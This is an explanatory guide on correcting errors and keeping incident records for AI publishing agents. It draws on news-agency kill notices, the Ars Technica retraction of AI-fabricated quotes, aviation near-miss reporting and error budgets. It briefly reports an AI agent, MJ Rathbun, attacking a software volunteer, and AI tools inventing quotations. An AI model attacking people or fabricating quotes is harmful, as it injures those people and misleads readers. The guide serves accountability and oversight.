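Some publishers fix errors without telling readers. In April 2026, the Sacramento Bee used an AI tool to produce a new version of its reporters' story about sexual assault allegations. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Erroneous AI* (2026), one sentence mixed up the experiences of different women. The original reporters had reviewed the new version but missed the error. The newspaper later removed the sentence without printing a correction. Its owner, McClatchy, said an editor had found it unclear which of four anonymous witnesses the statement came from.

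Some academic publishers also correct articles without telling readers what changed. *Academ-AI* (2024) documents journal articles that contained "Regenerate response", the label of a ChatGPT button, which authors had evidently copied along with the text. In several cases, publishers later removed the phrase without a formal correction. One journal said only that it had republished the article with "minor changes".

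Publishers can lose readers' trust by correcting errors openly, so they have a reason to edit silently and hope not to be caught. News Co/Lab's *The Corrections Dilemma* (2023) describes an experiment in which 2,862 people read a simulated Twitter feed that included a false tweet attributed to the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation. Seeing a retraction made people's beliefs more accurate but lowered their trust in the outlet. The experiment measured trust just after people read one retraction, so it can't show how readers regard a publisher that has corrected its errors for years.

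### Corrections, withdrawals and kills

News agencies can't correct their errors silently because other publishers have already copied the text, so they send notices graded by how serious the error is. The International Fact-Checking Network's page *Criteria 6.5* reproduces the Reuters policy, which has three grades.

| Notice | Fault | Who decides | What subscribers should do |
|---|---|---|---|
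| Refile | A typing error or similar slip that doesn't change the meaning | A regional editing desk | Use the new version |
| Correction | A substantive error, including nearly any wrong number | A regional editing desk | Use the new version, which states what was wrong |
| Withdrawal, or "kill" | A story too flawed to correct | The head of the desk, with a bureau chief or specialist editor | Remove the story |

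Every notice must state exactly why Reuters is changing the story. Staff may not hide an error by issuing an update that leaves out the false quotation or price. A more senior editor must approve any sensitive withdrawal and may refer it to the global ethics and standards editor.

Kill notices can require clients to delete material as well as stop using it. In 2024, news agencies withdrew a photograph of the Princess of Wales because somebody had altered it. Digital Camera World's *Agencies issue 'Kill Notice' for Princess of Wales photo* reports that Agence France-Presse told its clients to stop using the picture, remove it from all their online services and delete it from their servers. Mediaite's *Associated Press, Reuters Issue ‘Kill Notice’ For Palace’s ‘Manipulated’ Kate Middleton Photo* reports that AP said the source appeared to have manipulated the image, while Agence France-Presse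 mentioned only an "editorial issue".

A fast notice doesn't guarantee that subscribers act on it. AP took 35 minutes to kill a hoax story about General Electric's taxes (KUNC, *AP Kills Story Based On Fake Press Release About GE's Taxes*, 2011). In 2013, AP took 98 minutes to withdraw a story wrongly linking a candidate for governor of Virginia to a fraud case, and Poynter (2013) found that a few outlets still had the original up the next morning. Slower corrections can fail altogether. AP took six days to correct a report that a living Ukrainian journalist had been beaten to death. According to Poynter (2018), such corrections sometimes appear only on the agency's own website.

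A news agency can update the copies of a story on its subscribers' websites if their software accepts its changes automatically. Associated Press' *STORY REMOVED* (2025) is a notice on the website of WTOP, a Washington radio station, that replaces an outdated editorial and states that a new version will follow. The operator of a publishing agent can rarely update copies of a post automatically, so they usually have to write to the people who copied it.

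AP applies a similar rule to its social media. Daniszewski announced in *Statement on why AP deletes Clinton tweet* that staff must remove and correct any tweet that is wrong, misleading, unclear or possibly unfair. Deleting a false post without a correction would leave people who saw it misinformed.

Reuters lets the team responsible for a false automated alert publish a short advisory at once, before an editing desk formally withdraws the alert. An operator could do the same with a message such as "Our 8 a.m. post about the bicycle shop was wrong. We will post details later." Such a message takes a minute to write and doesn't require knowing how the error happened.

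### How Ars Technica retracted an article

On 13 February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published an article about MJ Rathbun, the agent that had attacked the software volunteer Scott Shambaugh. The article attributed quotations to Shambaugh's blog that he had never written. Shambaugh publicly asked for a correction and an explanation.

Accounts differ on how quickly Ars Technica removed the article. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* says it came down two days after publication. But a comment on Shambaugh's blog quotes an Ars Technica staff member who wrote that the site had pulled the story and was investigating, but would probably have nothing to report until Monday because it was Friday afternoon. If the comment is accurate, the false quotations were removed within hours.

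In an *Editor's Note* (2026) published that Sunday, Ars Technica admitted that an AI tool had made up the quotations, called this a serious failure and said that a review of recent work had found no other problems. Futurism's *Drawing Lines* confirmed that the site also fired its senior AI reporter, who co-wrote the article.

The site was right to use the equivalent of a kill notice for a fault that had ruined the story, state what was wrong, and check earlier articles. However, removing the whole article also removed its accurate reporting. The Wisconsin State Journal handled a similar case differently in July 2025, after printing a front-page story that quoted a source invented by AI. The newspaper replaced the story the same day with a newly reported one and a notice explaining why, according to *As AI changes the media landscape, how can local news keep pace?* (Shreiner, 2026). Readers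 still got the news about the city's plans. The newspaper then fired the reporter for using AI software that the newspaper's owner had installed on her work computer.

Neither dismissal explains how an invented quotation got past the editors. Shambaugh's blog blocks AI tools, and he guesses that the reporter's tool couldn't open the page and made up plausible quotations instead. If so, a program could have prevented the error by holding back any draft that quotes a page the tool failed to load.

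### Learning from near misses

The aviation industry has long collected reports of errors that did no harm. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

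The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential reports to NASA, which can't punish them and removes their names before sharing the reports. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

For a publishing agent, most near misses are vetoed drafts. An invented quotation caught in review reveals the same fault as a published one, and the operator can learn from it without anyone being hurt. But near-miss reports can't show how common an error is. NASA warns against using its reports that way because people choose whether to send them.

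Software companies try to get similar honesty through blameless incident reviews. The reviewers assume that everyone acted sensibly given what they knew, then reconstruct the events in order and ask what let the fault through at each step. They finish with a list of changes and the person responsible for each. Someone who expects to be punished for approving a bad post has a strong reason to fix it without telling anyone.

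In an incident record, "the model hallucinated" is as unhelpful an explanation as "the pilot made a mistake". The operator could more usefully write that the agent received a web page's title without its text, and that nothing in the software stopped it from quoting the page. Even if the review doesn't assign blame, the operator is still responsible to anyone the post harmed.

### An error budget for the social account

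Google's engineers popularised the error budget, an agreed limit on how much a service can fail before developers stop releasing new features. If a service is supposed to work 99.9% of the time, it can be down for about 43 minutes in 30 days. Once it has used up those minutes, developers release only repairs until the service is meeting its target again.

Suppose the social account's operator accepts a 2% defect rate over 13 weeks. The agent publishes 455 posts in that time, so the budget is about nine bad posts. A reviewer who reads every post after publication and recognises 40% of the bad ones would find 3.6 of the nine on average, so the operator should stop making changes when the reviewer finds the fourth.

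If the true defect rate is 1%, there is about an 11% chance that the reviewer will find four bad posts in a quarter by chance alone. If it is 5%, the reviewer will find the fourth after about 40 days on average. An operator who has only a tenth of the posts checked can't use the same limit, because each bad post found represents about 25 published bad posts. Finding even one then suggests that the agent has exceeded its budget.

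During a freeze on changes, the operator keeps the current model, adds no new subjects and edits the prompt only to make repairs. The agent can keep posting. The operator lifts the freeze when the reviewer's count for the latest 13 weeks falls below four. A budget is suitable only for minor errors, since operators should not plan to accept any false accusations. A single false accusation should pause the agent, however much of the budget is left.

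The budget also gives an operator who is eager to try a new model a reason to overlook a doubtful post or read fewer posts. To prevent this, the operator should decide beforehand what counts as a bad post and how many posts the reviewer will read. Vetoed drafts shouldn't count against the budget, because that would discourage the reviewer from catching errors.

### Would an incident database accept a minor false post?

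Public databases record AI failures from many organisations. The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project, accepts reports of events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Its entry for the Ars Technica case includes the site's editor's note, 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, and other coverage.

The OECD counts an event as an AI incident only if it leads to actual harm, which can include harm to property. It also runs a monitor that finds incidents in the news. The monitor's entry *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026) has an AI-generated summary, so researchers using the monitor should check the original reports.

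Suppose the social account says that a bicycle shop, Alder Street Cycles, is closing for good, when it is only closing for a week to replace its floor, and the shop loses a few sales. The AI Incident Database's definition of an incident covers this, and the OECD's might, if lost sales count as harm to property. But neither the database nor the OECD would be likely to list it, because no journalist would have written about it.

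Press coverage matters more than the definitions in determining which errors enter incident databases. In 2026, Prism News, an automated local news site, reported a flood death in Gallup, New Mexico, as recent, though it had happened in another year. It also presented a 2020 robbery as new, in a story that was shared about 250 times on Facebook. Straight Arrow News' *When AI reports the news, facts don’t always get in the way* describes how local officials and police publicly challenged the reports, and how another news outlet covered the dispute. With that coverage, a database could easily include these errors. Prism later published an article about officials' warnings against AI news without mentioning that the warnings were about Prism.

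Operators can use these databases to find kinds of failure they haven't thought of. They need their own records for the small errors.

### A minimal incident record

The following record covers the false post about the bicycle shop.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Post 1,412: "Alder Street Cycles closes for good this Saturday" |
| Time published | Tuesday 6 October 2026, 8:00 |
| Model and prompt version | Model A, September version; prompt 14; persona file 6 |
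| Inputs | Shop's notice of a one-week closure; forum comment saying it was "shutting Saturday". The agent followed the comment. |
| Reviewer's decision and reason | Published unread: outside the 10% sample, and no filter marked it |
| How the fault was noticed | The owner emailed after two customers came to collect their bicycles early |
| Detection delay | 54 hours; 11 later posts |
| People affected | The owner and two employees; two customers; about 640 people saw the post |
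| Remedy | Post deleted and correction posted within 30 minutes; two accounts that had shared it informed; claim removed from the agent's memory |
| Rule changed | Hold any post saying a named business is closing until the reviewer has confirmed it with the business |

The software should save the first four fields for every post, since nobody knows in advance which post will cause trouble. It should save the text of the inputs as well as their web addresses, because the forum comment may be gone by Thursday. A person can fill in the remaining fields in about ten minutes.

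Recording the model and prompt versions lets the operator try to reproduce the error. They can give the same notice and comment to the same model 20 times with its posting tool switched off, then repeat the test with a revised prompt. If the agent announces a permanent closure in 12 of the first 20 drafts and none of the second 20, the revision probably works.

The detection delay is more useful when the operator compares it across incidents. If readers find every error within hours but the reviewer usually takes weeks, the operator should make it easier for readers to complain. The number of people who saw a post is a poor measure of harm, since most of the 640 people who saw this one will never visit the shop and nearly all the harm fell on the owner.

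### Counting vetoes and everything published

An incident count means little without the number of items published. Six known errors in 13 weeks would be 1.3% of the social account's 455 posts, but only 0.2% of the 2,730 community replies. The operator also has to record how many items the reviewer checked, because a reviewer who reads twice as many posts will find about twice as many errors.

Leaving vetoes out of the incident record can hide a serious decline in the agent's drafts. Suppose that in each of two quarters the agent publishes 455 posts and readers find two bad ones. In the first quarter, the reviewer also stopped three bad drafts, so at least 5 of 458 drafts were bad, or 1.1%. In the second quarter, the reviewer stopped 25, so at least 27 of 480 were bad, or 5.6%. Readers saw no difference, but the share of drafts known to be bad had risen about fivefold. An operator who looked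 only at published errors might decide the reviewer was no longer needed.

Reviewers sometimes veto good drafts, so the record should include the reason for each veto. Every few months, someone other than the reviewer could reread ten vetoed drafts and decide which should have been published. This would give a rough estimate of how often the reviewer blocks good drafts, which the operator needs to judge whether review is worthwhile.

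### Public and private logs

A public log of an agent's errors lets readers judge the agent and makes it harder for the operator to forget embarrassing ones. It also helps correct false claims, although News Co/Lab's *Journalism corrections in theory and practice* (2019) notes that corrected stories never reach as many people as the originals. The operator should post each correction where the error appeared, because few people who saw a false post will visit a separate corrections page.

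For some errors, a correction that leaves the error visible repeats the harm. In 2011, Reuters began putting a note at the top of retracted articles and striking through the incorrect part, as iMediaEthics' *Reuters Changes Retraction Practices* reports. Readers can see exactly what the agency got wrong, which is ideal for an incorrect share price. But if the struck-through sentence falsely accuses a café owner of theft, readers can still see the accusation beside his name, and search engines and other AI agents can still find it.

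The bicycle shop would probably want a correction that names it and says it is staying open. The café owner might prefer one that says only, "We removed a post that made a false accusation against a local resident." But some falsely accused people want a public statement that clears their name. The operator should ask the person what they want before publishing the correction, unless the false claim is still spreading and needs an immediate reply.

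Keeping a private log and a public one solves most of the problem. The private log contains the full record, including names and the original text. The public log lists the date of each error, what kind it was, how long it took to detect and how it was remedied, along with totals for items published, checked, vetoed and corrected. It names people only if they agree. A public log without details is harder for outsiders to verify, so an operator with many readers could let an independent person compare the two logs once a year.

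The private log needs protection because it collects the agent's most harmful claims in one place. Only people who handle complaints should have access, and the operator should remove names once they are no longer needed for a complaint or legal claim. Like the review log, it should be inaccessible to the agent.
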